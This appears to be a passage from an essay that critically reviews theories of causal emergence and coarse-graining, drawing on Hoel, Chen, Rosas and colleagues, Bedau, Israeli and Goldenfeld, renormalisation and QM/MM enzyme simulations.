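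The revised theory therefore avoids Aaronson's objection as he worded it, but his main point still applies. The macro description still contains no information about the future that the micro description lacks. It scores higher because it uses less of its capacity on distinctions that make no difference. This version measures how efficient the compression is, whereas Hoel set out to show that macro scales add something beyond compression. The version based on sufficiency and necessity does not involve the same division, but it mixes the two kinds of gain in Eells's measure, one of which comes from describing the effect less precisely.

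Hoel answers that prediction and causation are different. The positions of all the particles in a room would predict a thermostat's reading. But the room's temperature was necessary for that reading, while the exact arrangement of particles was not, since many others would have produced it. This is the strongest part of Hoel's case, but it is a claim about which cause to name, and Dewhurst could accept it.

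It is also unclear how often causal emergence happens outside models. It disappears if every micro state leads to exactly one next state and no two lead to the same one, as is true of the complete states of an isolated system in classical mechanics. Hoel acknowledges this limit but replies that such a description would have to cover the whole universe, leaving nobody outside it to intervene. Nearly all scientific models cover less than that and contain noise from whatever they leave out. This is a good defence of using the measure on scientific models, but it also means that a gain may reflect what the modeller left out rather than any uncertainty in nature.

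### Building systems with chosen scales

A single path covers only a few of the possible groupings. Four states can be grouped in 15 ways and eight in 4,140. In *Engineering Emergence*, Jansma and Hoel (2025) extended the revised theory to all possible groupings. They credit a scale only with the causal power it has beyond that of the best finer scale from which it can be built. Most groupings add nothing. In one five-state system, with a starting state, two states that form a cycle and two end states, only five of the 52 groupings received credit. The grouping that separated the start, the cycle and the end received the most.

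They then asked whether they could design a system in which only one macro scale receives credit. Their method uses cycles. Suppose states 1, 2 and 3 form a loop in which the system moves to the next state with probability 0.8 and stays put with probability 0.2, while a system in state 4 always stays there. The micro description scores 0.73. Merging 1 and 2 lowers the score to 0.59, because we no longer know whether the system is about to leave the pair. Merging the whole loop raises it to 1, because the system never leaves the loop. No other grouping scores above 0.73, so this is the only macro scale that receives credit. Jansma and Hoel did the same for systems with 877 possible groupings, and could choose how many macro states that scale had.

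They overstate their result when they describe such a system as driven by a single macro scale, since in the small example the micro description already scores 0.73 and the loop adds only 0.27. They have shown that simple changes to a system's transitions can control which groupings make it look orderly.

Jansma and Hoel also grew networks of 40 states, in which each new state linked to an existing one, with a bias towards those that already had many links. When this bias was weak, most of the credit went to scales close to the micro level. When it was strong, the network approached a star shape, with nearly every state leading to the same hub, and coarse scales received most of the credit. The credit was most varied near the point where a state's chance of gaining a link is proportional to the number it already has. They ran five networks at each setting, all with known transition probabilities,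 so the results describe models, not real systems. They also dropped the test for misleading groupings, saying it made no significant difference but giving no data, so Eberhardt and Lee's criticisms could again apply to any scale that would have failed it.

### Does causal power peak at an intermediate scale?

In *A Law of Emergence*, Chen (2025) makes the much more general claim that causal power is always greatest at an intermediate scale in a broad class of systems with local interactions. Chen divides a grid into square blocks, sets the average value of each block, and measures how much information that average gives about the block's average one step later. Larger blocks have less noise because random fluctuations cancel out. But Chen argues that a very large block cannot respond as a unit because influence takes time to travel, so causal power should be greatest at an intermediate block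 size.

The argument has three assumptions:

- The intervention sets the sites in a block independently of one another, around the chosen average.
- The fraction *s* of that average that carries over to the next step shrinks as the block gets wider. In two dimensions, it must eventually shrink faster than 1/ℓ, where ℓ is the block's width.
- The variance of the noise is inversely proportional to the number of sites in the block.

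In two dimensions, the information is then at least

½ log₂(1 + *C s*²ℓ²)

where *C* is a constant. At first ℓ² grows faster than *s*² shrinks, and later the reverse is true, so this expression has a peak.

The second assumption is doubtful. Chen's appendix gives the example of diffusion, for which *s* is about 1 − *c*/ℓ², with *c* another constant. Here *s* increases with block size, because material leaves a block only through its edges, and a large block has less edge for its size. If *c* is 1, *s* is 0.75 for a block two sites wide and 0.99 for a block ten sites wide. The expression above then keeps growing instead of peaking. Even where the assumption holds, a peak in the least possible amount of information does not prove that the actual amount peaks.

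Chen tested the prediction on two simulations, both on 64 by 64 grids. One was the Ising model, in which magnetic spins tend to line up with their neighbours. In the other, 400 agents laid and followed chemical trails, much as ants do.

| Block width | Ising model (bits per block) | Trail-following agents (bits per block) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03 | 0.63 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.76 |
| 4 | 0.69 | 0.76 |
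| 8 | 1.32 | 0.86 |
| 16 | 1.46 | 0.75 |
| 32 | 1.08 | 0.73 |

Each figure for the agents has a standard error of about 0.05, so the peak at a width of 8 could easily be chance. The Ising peak is much larger than its errors, but it is unclear whether Chen's proposed cause is the right one. In the published procedure, every block receives the same target at the same time. A large block is therefore surrounded by others with the same target, so the slow spread of influence should not weaken its response.

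The peak also depends on counting information per block. The grid contains 4,096 blocks of width 1 but only 16 of width 16. If we multiply the Ising figures by the number of blocks, as a rough estimate of what the whole grid could carry, the peak moves to a width of 2. As with Hoel's measures, the scale with the highest value depends on what we divide by. *A Law of Emergence* offers an interesting conjecture and one suggestive simulation but does not establish a law.

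Intermediate scales are often useful in physics for specific reasons that do not depend on a general peak in causal power. McKenzie emphasises scales at which new entities appear that interact only weakly with one another, which makes them easier to understand than the original parts. Physicists find such scales by studying each kind of material.

### Noble's denial of a privileged level

Hoel presents the theory partly as an answer to Denis Noble's claim that biology has no privileged level of causation. Jansma and Hoel regard that claim as a form of relativism that cannot explain why some descriptions work so much better than others. For example, a computer scientist who grouped a machine's transistors at random would learn very little about what the machine does.

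The conflict is smaller than this suggests, because Noble denies only that any level is privileged a priori. Hoel's calculations have to be done separately for each system, and sometimes the micro description has more causal power. The revised theory is closer to Noble's view than the original was, because it allows several scales to contribute causal power. Chen's law would be a more serious challenge, because biologists could then conclude, before examining a system, that its best level was somewhere in the middle.

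The levels also differ, since Noble's are levels of composition and Hoel's are levels of grain. McKenzie describes one attempt to connect the two, in which Brennan Klein, Hoel and colleagues applied the original theory to networks of protein interactions in more than 1,800 species. Grouping the proteins reduced noise, generally more in multicellular organisms than in single-celled ones. But these networks show only which proteins interact, not how changing a protein affects the cell. To learn whether the groups are better causes than the single proteins, biologists would have to intervene on both and compare the effects on the same outcome.

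## Whether prediction needs more than one scale

Scientists use coarse descriptions mainly because they help with prediction, whether or not they have more causal power. According to classical physics, someone who knew the exact position and velocity of every molecule in and around a room could work out where each one would be an hour later. Nobody can do this, but a few numbers, such as the thermostat's setting, the heater's power and the weather outside, predict the room's temperature quite well. The question of whether prediction needs more than one scale therefore divides into three:

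- Would complete knowledge of the micro state be enough in principle?
- Could someone with limited measurements and computing power use that knowledge?
- Is a macro description enough on its own?

A complete description of a room's molecules is enough to predict both the room's temperature and the path of a single molecule, and adding large-scale quantities such as temperature to that description improves neither prediction. Large-scale quantities alone are very nearly enough to predict the room's temperature, but they are not enough to predict a single molecule's path, because the temperature tells us almost nothing about where that molecule will go.

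A cubic metre of office air contains about 2.5 × 10²⁵ molecules, and *Prediction* (2010) notes that each one's path becomes unpredictable after a few collisions. A molecule travels nearly 200 times its own width between collisions, so an error in its direction grows roughly two-hundredfold with each collision. An error of one part in a billion ruins the prediction after four collisions, which take less than a billionth of a second. Predicting one second ahead would require starting values with more than ten billion digits. Under quantum mechanics, positions and velocities cannot both be that exact, so "yes in principle" has to mean that the complete quantum state fixes the probabilities of what happens next.

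### When a macro description is closed

A macro description is closed if its own state predicts its future as well as the full micro state does. When a system moves between micro states with fixed probabilities, a macro description that groups those states is closed if and only if all the micro states in a group have the same total probability of moving to each other group.

Suppose a system has three states, and we group 1 and 2 as *A* and call state 3 *B*. If states 1 and 2 each move to *B* with probability 0.3, knowing that the system is in *A* is enough to predict a 30 per cent chance of moving to *B* at the next step and a 49 per cent chance of staying in *A* for the next two steps. Learning that the system is in state 1 would not improve either prediction.

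If state 1 moves to *B* with probability 0.1 and state 2 with probability 0.5, the grouping fails. When the two states are equally likely, the average of 0.3 is correct for one step, but it may not stay correct. If the system never moves directly between 1 and 2, then the longer it has been in *A*, the more likely it is to be in state 1, because it tends to leave state 2 sooner. Its chance of leaving *A* falls from 30 per cent at the first step to 24 per cent at the second and 19 per cent at the third. The system's macro history therefore predicts its next move better than its present macro state alone, and its micro state predicts it better still.

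The closure test is stricter than a gain in effective information. Eberhardt and Lee's criticism applies to an ambiguous grouping that raises effective information but is not closed. The test resembles Woodward's requirement that a macro cause have the same effect however the lower level realises it. Butterfield's case, in which micro and macro dynamics agree, is the version of the test without probabilities. Haken's slaving principle provides an approximately closed description near a critical point, where the fast modes closely follow the order parameter.

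### Macro processes that run like software

Rosas, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *Software in the natural world*, compare closed macro descriptions to computer programs. When a program adds two numbers, the result depends on the numbers and not on the exact states of the electrons in the transistors. They define three kinds of closure:

- A macro process has informational closure if its own history predicts its future as well as the micro history does.
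- It has causal closure if every difference in the micro history that matters to the macro future also shows up in the macro history. To test this, they sort the possible macro histories into classes that predict the same macro future, do the same with the micro histories, and check that the two sets of classes match.
- It has computational closure if merging the classes that predict the micro process produces the classes that predict the macro process.

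Informational and causal closure are provably equivalent. If the macro state depends only on the present micro state, either one also implies computational closure, but computational closure does not imply either. A grouping that passes the test in the three-state example has all three kinds of closure.

"Causal closure" here means that a macro description includes everything relevant to its own future. Kim's exclusion argument has a premise of the same name, but that premise is about the micro level. A computer can satisfy both, because the physics of its electrons may be complete while its program also predicts the output.

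The definitions of informational and causal closure both concern which differences in the past help to predict the macro future, so their equivalence is less surprising than Rosas and colleagues suggest it may be. They caution that we can use causal closure to predict what interventions would do only if the micro description includes everything relevant.

Their clearest example is the Ehrenfest model of a gas in two connected chambers. At each step, the model picks one of *n* molecules at random and moves it to the other chamber with probability *q*. If the left chamber holds *z* molecules, that count falls by one with probability *qz*/*n* and rises by one with probability *q*(*n* − *z*)/*n*. With 40 molecules, 30 of them on the left, and *q* equal to one half, these probabilities are 37.5 and 12.5 per cent. About 848 million arrangements put 30 molecules on the left, and the probabilities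 are the same for all of them. The count is therefore closed, and its future can be predicted as well from 41 macro states as from about a trillion micro states.

The count is closed because the model ignores where molecules are within a chamber. In a real gas, molecules near the opening are more likely to pass through it, so the count is only approximately closed.

Even in simple models, a natural macro variable may not be closed. Rosas and colleagues show that energy is closed in a model of magnetic spins that treats every spin alike. But energy is not closed in a ring of six spins where only neighbours interact, so that the energy depends on the number of boundaries between up and down regions. If one spin is up and five are down, there are two boundaries, and flipping the up spin removes both. If three neighbouring spins are up and three are down, there are also two boundaries, but no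 single flip can reduce the number. The two states have the same energy but different possible next energies.

A system can also have several closed descriptions, one within another. For example, a random walker might move through a network with two communities of ten nodes each and three of twenty, with strong links inside communities and weak links between them. Knowing the walker's current community is enough to predict which community comes next. Knowing only the size of the current community is enough to predict the size of the next one.

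Closure can save a lot of computing. In one model of refugees moving between places, the numbers of people in each place are closed under certain conditions, so researchers can simulate those numbers without simulating each person. The amount of computing then depends mainly on the number of places.

Closed descriptions are not always interesting. A description that puts every state in one group is closed, and so is one that records only random noise, but Rosas and colleagues class both as computationally trivial. McKenzie, who defines emergence by novelty, finds it unclear how the three closures relate to that definition. These cases suggest that the relation is loose, because a description can be closed without containing anything new.

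### Patterns with no shortcut

A system can have a simple and complete micro rule and still be hard to predict. In the Game of Life, a living cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes to life if exactly three are. Bedau contrasts this with Spreading Life, in which a dead cell comes to life if at least one neighbour is alive, and living cells never die. In Spreading Life, a single living cell grows into a square 2*t* + 1 cells wide after *t* steps, so we can calculate that 4,004,001 cells will be alive after 1,000 steps without simulating each one.

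Nobody has found a comparable formula for the Game of Life. The R pentomino, a starting pattern of five living cells, expands into a mass that keeps changing shape and producing gliders until it settles down after 1,103 steps. Bedau holds that the only way to discover this is to run the game. He later described this kind of emergence as "explanatory incompressibility" in *Is Weak Emergence Just in the Mind?* (2008).

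Bedau argues that even a "Laplacian supercalculator" many orders of magnitude faster than any human would have to go through every step to predict a weakly emergent pattern. Whether a pattern is weakly emergent does not depend on what anyone has discovered so far. If someone found a shortcut tomorrow, it would show that the pattern had never been weakly emergent.

This makes incompressibility hard to establish in a particular case, though the evidence is strong for the Game of Life in general. The mathematician John Conway, who devised the game, proved that its patterns can form a universal computer, which can carry out any possible computation. Alan Turing's work then implies that no single method can tell, for every starting pattern, whether it will eventually die out. But this does not rule out a shortcut for the R pentomino, and some other patterns do have shortcuts. Bill Gosper's 1984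 Hashlife algorithm stores the results for recurring blocks, so it can skip enormous numbers of steps in regular patterns. Bedau accepts that incompressibility comes in degrees.

A system's broad behaviour can be easy to predict even when its details are incompressible. Bedau changes the rule so that birth and survival both require exactly two living neighbours. Nearly every starting pattern then spreads into a disorderly mass that keeps growing. Moving one living cell at the start changes the details but not the kind of growth. If birth and survival both require exactly three living neighbours, patterns quickly shrink to a few small remnants. Bedau learned these regularities by watching many runs, much as we learn from experience that rocks break windows. He still has to simulate every step to find out exactly which cells will be alive.

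Berenstain argues in *Strengthening Weak Emergence* that weak emergence requires compressible macro states as well as the lack of a shortcut. This is a sensible addition, because otherwise a system that produced only noise could qualify.

### Coarse-graining 256 simple rules

The physicist Stephen Wolfram suggested that systems without shortcuts for predicting them are common in nature, and that this is why scientists struggle to model complex systems. Israeli and Goldenfeld replied in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems* (2004) that scientists rarely want every detail. They used the 256 elementary cellular automata to test whether such systems could have simpler coarse descriptions. Each automaton is a row of cells with values of 0 or 1, and a rule that determines a cell's next value from its current value and those of its two neighbours. These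 three values have eight possible combinations, and a rule assigns 0 or 1 to each, so there are 2⁸ = 256 rules.

Israeli and Goldenfeld divided the row into blocks of *N* cells and looked for a way to replace each block with one coarse cell. They required that, from every starting row, running the original rule for *N* steps and then coarse-graining give exactly the same result as coarse-graining first and then running a coarse rule for one step. This is a test for closure in a system without randomness.

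Their longer paper, *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems* (2006), includes rule 184, a model of traffic. A 1 is a car and a 0 is an empty stretch of road. At each step, a car moves one cell to the right if that cell is empty; otherwise it stays put. If we divide the road into pairs of cells and record only the number of cars in each pair, the description is closed. Over two steps, one car passes from a pair to the next exactly when the first pair contains at least one car and the second is not full. It makes no difference which half of a pair a single car is in.

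The table follows a jam of three full pairs, with one new car arriving from the left every two steps.

| Step | Cars in seven neighbouring pairs |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 0, 0 |
| 2 | 1, 2, 2, 2, 1, 1, 0 |
| 4 | 2, 2, 2, 1, 1, 1, 1 |

The jam moves back one pair every two steps, although cars only move forwards. We can predict this perfectly from the counts alone, without knowing each car's exact position. Even so, each car responds only to the cell in front of it.

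Israeli and Goldenfeld found coarse-grainings for 240 of the 256 rules. The 16 exceptions were rules 30, 45, 106 and 154, and their versions with left and right or 0 and 1 swapped. The number of possible coarse-grainings grows so quickly with block size that they could search exhaustively only up to blocks of four cells when coarse-graining one elementary rule to another.

Song and Grochow (2020), in *An Improved Algorithm for Coarse-Graining Cellular Automata*, extended this search to blocks of seven cells. A brute-force search at that size would have to check about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possibilities, but their program discarded whole groups as soon as a contradiction appeared, and it ran on an ordinary laptop. It found 56 new coarse-grainings, all for blocks of five or six cells, but none for the 16 exceptions. Nobody has proved that those 16 rules cannot be coarse-grained, so larger blocks might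 still work.

### What the coarse rules leave out

The figure of 240 rules is less impressive than it sounds because some of the coarse-grainings preserve very little. Israeli and Goldenfeld distinguish two kinds of lost information. Irrelevant information does not affect the long-term behaviour of the original cells, so discarding it leaves that behaviour as complex as before. Relevant information does affect the cells, and its effects may spread without limit, but those effects never appear in the coarse description. A coarse rule can be simpler than the original only if it discards relevant information.

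Rule 146 produces patterns that look random. Its coarse version groups cells into blocks of three and records a block as 1 only when all three cells are 1. Under rule 146, three 1s in a row can come only from five 1s in a row at the previous step, so a long run of 1s loses one cell from each end at every step. A run of 30 cells shrinks to 10 in ten steps. The coarse rule, rule 128, reproduces this shrinking exactly and is very easy to predict.

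The coarse description records one pattern of three cells as 1 and the other seven as 0, so in a random starting row, one coarse cell in eight is a 1. After one coarse step, only one in 512 is, and after two, about one in 33,000. The coarse rule predicts the coarse row perfectly, but that row is soon almost entirely 0, while the original cells go on changing in a way that looks random.

Rule 110 is a stronger test because it is a universal computer and so has no general shortcut. Israeli and Goldenfeld divided it into blocks of five cells and recorded a 1 for the pattern 01010 and a 0 for everything else. Rule 110 can never produce 01010, so the coarse row is all 0s from the first step onward. They acknowledge that this is trivial. *Prediction* nevertheless cites the work as showing that rule 110 becomes "relatively simple and predictable" at the right grain, which overstates the result.

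They also found coarse versions of rule 110 that preserve much more. With blocks of 12 cells, for example, they could eliminate 1,131 of the 4,096 possible patterns. But these versions discard only irrelevant information, so they are as complex as the original. None of the coarse descriptions they report for rule 110 is therefore both simple and informative.

A more useful case is a universal automaton with 14 states per cell, designed by Jürgen Albert and Karel Culik. After Israeli and Goldenfeld filled in the unspecified parts of its rule, they could coarse-grain it to an automaton with four states that never change. The coarse version represents three kinds of lasting structure and leaves out everything more complicated.

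These results show that a system without a general shortcut can still have features that are easy to predict, though not necessarily the ones we care about. Israeli and Goldenfeld conclude that the system determines which coarse descriptions are valid, and that we choose among those according to our interests.

### Why many details stop mattering near a phase transition

Near some phase transitions, a coarse description is both simple and informative. When a magnet warms up, its magnetisation shrinks and reaches zero at a critical temperature. Similarly, when we heat a liquid and its vapour together in a sealed container, their densities become more alike and can become equal at a critical temperature. Close to that temperature *T*c, the magnetisation *m* follows

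*m* ∝ (*T*c − *T*)^β

where β is about 0.33 for magnets whose spins can point only in two opposite directions. The difference in density between a liquid and its vapour follows the same law with the same β. If either system gets eight times closer to its critical temperature, the quantity roughly halves. As Rizi explains, physicists place systems that share such behaviour in one universality class, although their microscopic parts may be very different.

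To see why the details stop mattering, we can replace each block of neighbouring spins with a single block spin, work out how the block spins affect one another, and repeat with larger and larger blocks. Physicists call this renormalisation. Close to the critical temperature, regions of aligned spins are much larger than the distance between atoms, so we can repeat the procedure many times before a block is as large as these regions.

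Each repetition strengthens some features of the description and weakens others. In this universality class in three dimensions, doubling the width of the blocks makes the distance from the critical temperature about three times as important. It also shrinks the slowest-fading detail to a little over half its previous size, so about 0.3 per cent of that detail remains after ten doublings. The description then depends mainly on the number of spatial dimensions and the symmetry of the order parameter, so two substances with very different forces between their atoms end up with almost the same description.

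One scale is therefore enough to predict β, but not the critical temperature, which depends on the forces between the atoms. Rizi gives about 450 °C for a fridge magnet, while the liquid and vapour of carbon dioxide become indistinguishable at 31 °C. Further from the transition, atomic details also affect other quantities. The explanation of universality also goes through every scale from single atoms to the large regions, even though the prediction needs only the largest.

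Universality differs from closure because it involves comparing different systems rather than the micro states of one system. A liquid and a magnet can have the same critical exponent β even if no simple macro description of either is exactly closed.

### An enzyme that needs two descriptions at once

Chemists who simulate an enzyme usually have to use two scales at once. An enzyme speeds up a chemical reaction in a small pocket called the active site. *Mechanistic Insights into SAM-Dependent Methyltransferases* explains that a classical model treats atoms as balls and bonds as springs. Such a model is fast enough for very large systems, but in its usual form it cannot represent bonds breaking and forming. A quantum model can, because it includes the electrons, but it needs far more computation. According to *Methods for the establishment of enzymatic mechanisms* (2026), simulations that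 use density functional theory, the most common quantum method, typically include no more than about 300 atoms of an enzyme.

The usual solution is a hybrid called QM/MM, short for quantum mechanics/molecular mechanics. It treats the reacting region quantum mechanically and the rest of the enzyme and the surrounding water classically. *Mathematical and computational modeling in biology at multiple scales* gives one way to combine the energies:

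*E* = *E*QM(reacting region) + *E*MM(surroundings) + *E*(interaction)

In the most common version, each atom in the surroundings has a fixed electric charge. The quantum calculation includes the pull of these charges on the electrons in the reacting region, so the surroundings can make a bond easier or harder to break. The electrons and nuclei of the reacting region in turn exert forces on the surrounding atoms, which move and change the electric field in the reacting region at the next step. The simulation also calculates the short-range attraction and repulsion between the two regions classically.

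In *Simulating enzyme catalysis with electrostatically embedded machine learning potentials*, Gradisteanu, Chan and colleagues (2026) tested how much of this exchange a simulation needs. They replaced the quantum calculation with a faster machine-learning model trained on reacting molecules without any surroundings. They then connected the model to the surroundings in different ways and compared the results with full QM/MM simulations. In one version, the electrons of the reacting region responded to the charges around them, a response left out of the simpler versions, called mechanical embedding.

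For both enzymes studied, only the version with responsive electrons agreed with the full simulations on how much the enzyme helped the reaction. One enzyme converts chorismate to prephenate, a step in making certain amino acids. The electrons' response to their surroundings changes as this reaction proceeds, so a fixed description of the reacting region is not enough. The comparison is with other simulations rather than laboratory measurements, so it shows what the two regions have to exchange but not how accurate the full simulations are.

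The results also depend on where the boundary between the regions lies. Berta, Csóka and colleagues (2026), in *Systematically Improvable and Locality Accelerated Enzymatic Reactivity Modeling*, note that results may keep changing until the quantum region includes several hundred atoms, although many studies stop at around 100. They studied Ras, a protein often mutated in cancer, with quantum regions of up to about 400 atoms. To reduce the computation required, they used an accurate quantum method only for the part where the bonds change, a faster quantum method for the rest of the quantum region, and classical charges for everything else.

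This reduced the computing time for a calculation to a few core hours (hours of work by one processor core). Earlier work by the same researchers had found that the combination was practically as accurate as the slower method applied to the whole quantum region, and took about twice as much computing time as the faster method used throughout. The part of the calculation that used the slower method ran 50 to 100 times faster. In this case, using more than one level of detail makes the calculation practical with almost no loss of accuracy.

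### Prediction and causal power

The enzyme simulation describes two neighbouring parts of one system, the reacting region and its surroundings, at different levels of detail. When the surroundings pull on the electrons, some atoms are affecting others. The classical charges are a simplified description of those atoms, not an additional cause. The enzyme therefore does not show that a whole influences its parts in a way that micro causes do not explain.

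Whether a prediction needs two scales also depends on the computing power available. Graphics processors and more efficient programs have only recently made quantum simulations of thousands of atoms possible. If faster computers can eventually simulate a whole enzyme this way, chemists may no longer need the classical description. The enzyme will still work exactly as it did before, because its causal powers cannot depend on how fast our computers are.

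Closure does not depend on computing power, but that does not make it better evidence that the macro level has causal power of its own. In the traffic model, the number of cars in each pair of cells predicts the jam perfectly, but so does the rule for individual cars. The macro description is closed because of the micro rule, which leaves nothing out.

Reductionists can mistakenly assume that a micro model is usable because it would be sufficient in principle. A list of every molecule's state doesn't help someone who cannot measure the molecules or do the calculation. Bedau's view that macro causes are sums of micro causes is compatible with this limit, since adding up the causes may take as long as watching the system.

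Macro descriptions would still be useful even with unlimited computing power. Suppose a computer followed all 40 molecules in the Ehrenfest model and correctly predicted how many would be on the left. That one calculation would not show that 848 million other arrangements had the same chances of gaining or losing a molecule on the left. To learn that, we would have to compare the arrangements and notice that only the number on the left matters, and that number is the macro description.

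Evidence for independent causal power would have to come from an organised system for which a micro model gave the wrong answer despite having accurate laws, complete inputs and enough computing power. Early enzyme simulations gave wrong answers because they used approximate quantum methods. *Chemical accuracy in QM/MM calculations on enzyme-catalysed reactions* (2007) reports that, for chorismate mutase and one other enzyme, the calculated energy barriers typically differed from experiment by 50 per cent or more. For a barrier of 15 kilocalories per mole, a 50 per cent error changes the predicted reaction rate about 300,000-fold. More accurate quantum methods brought both barriers close to the measured values without adding any influence from the enzyme as a whole.
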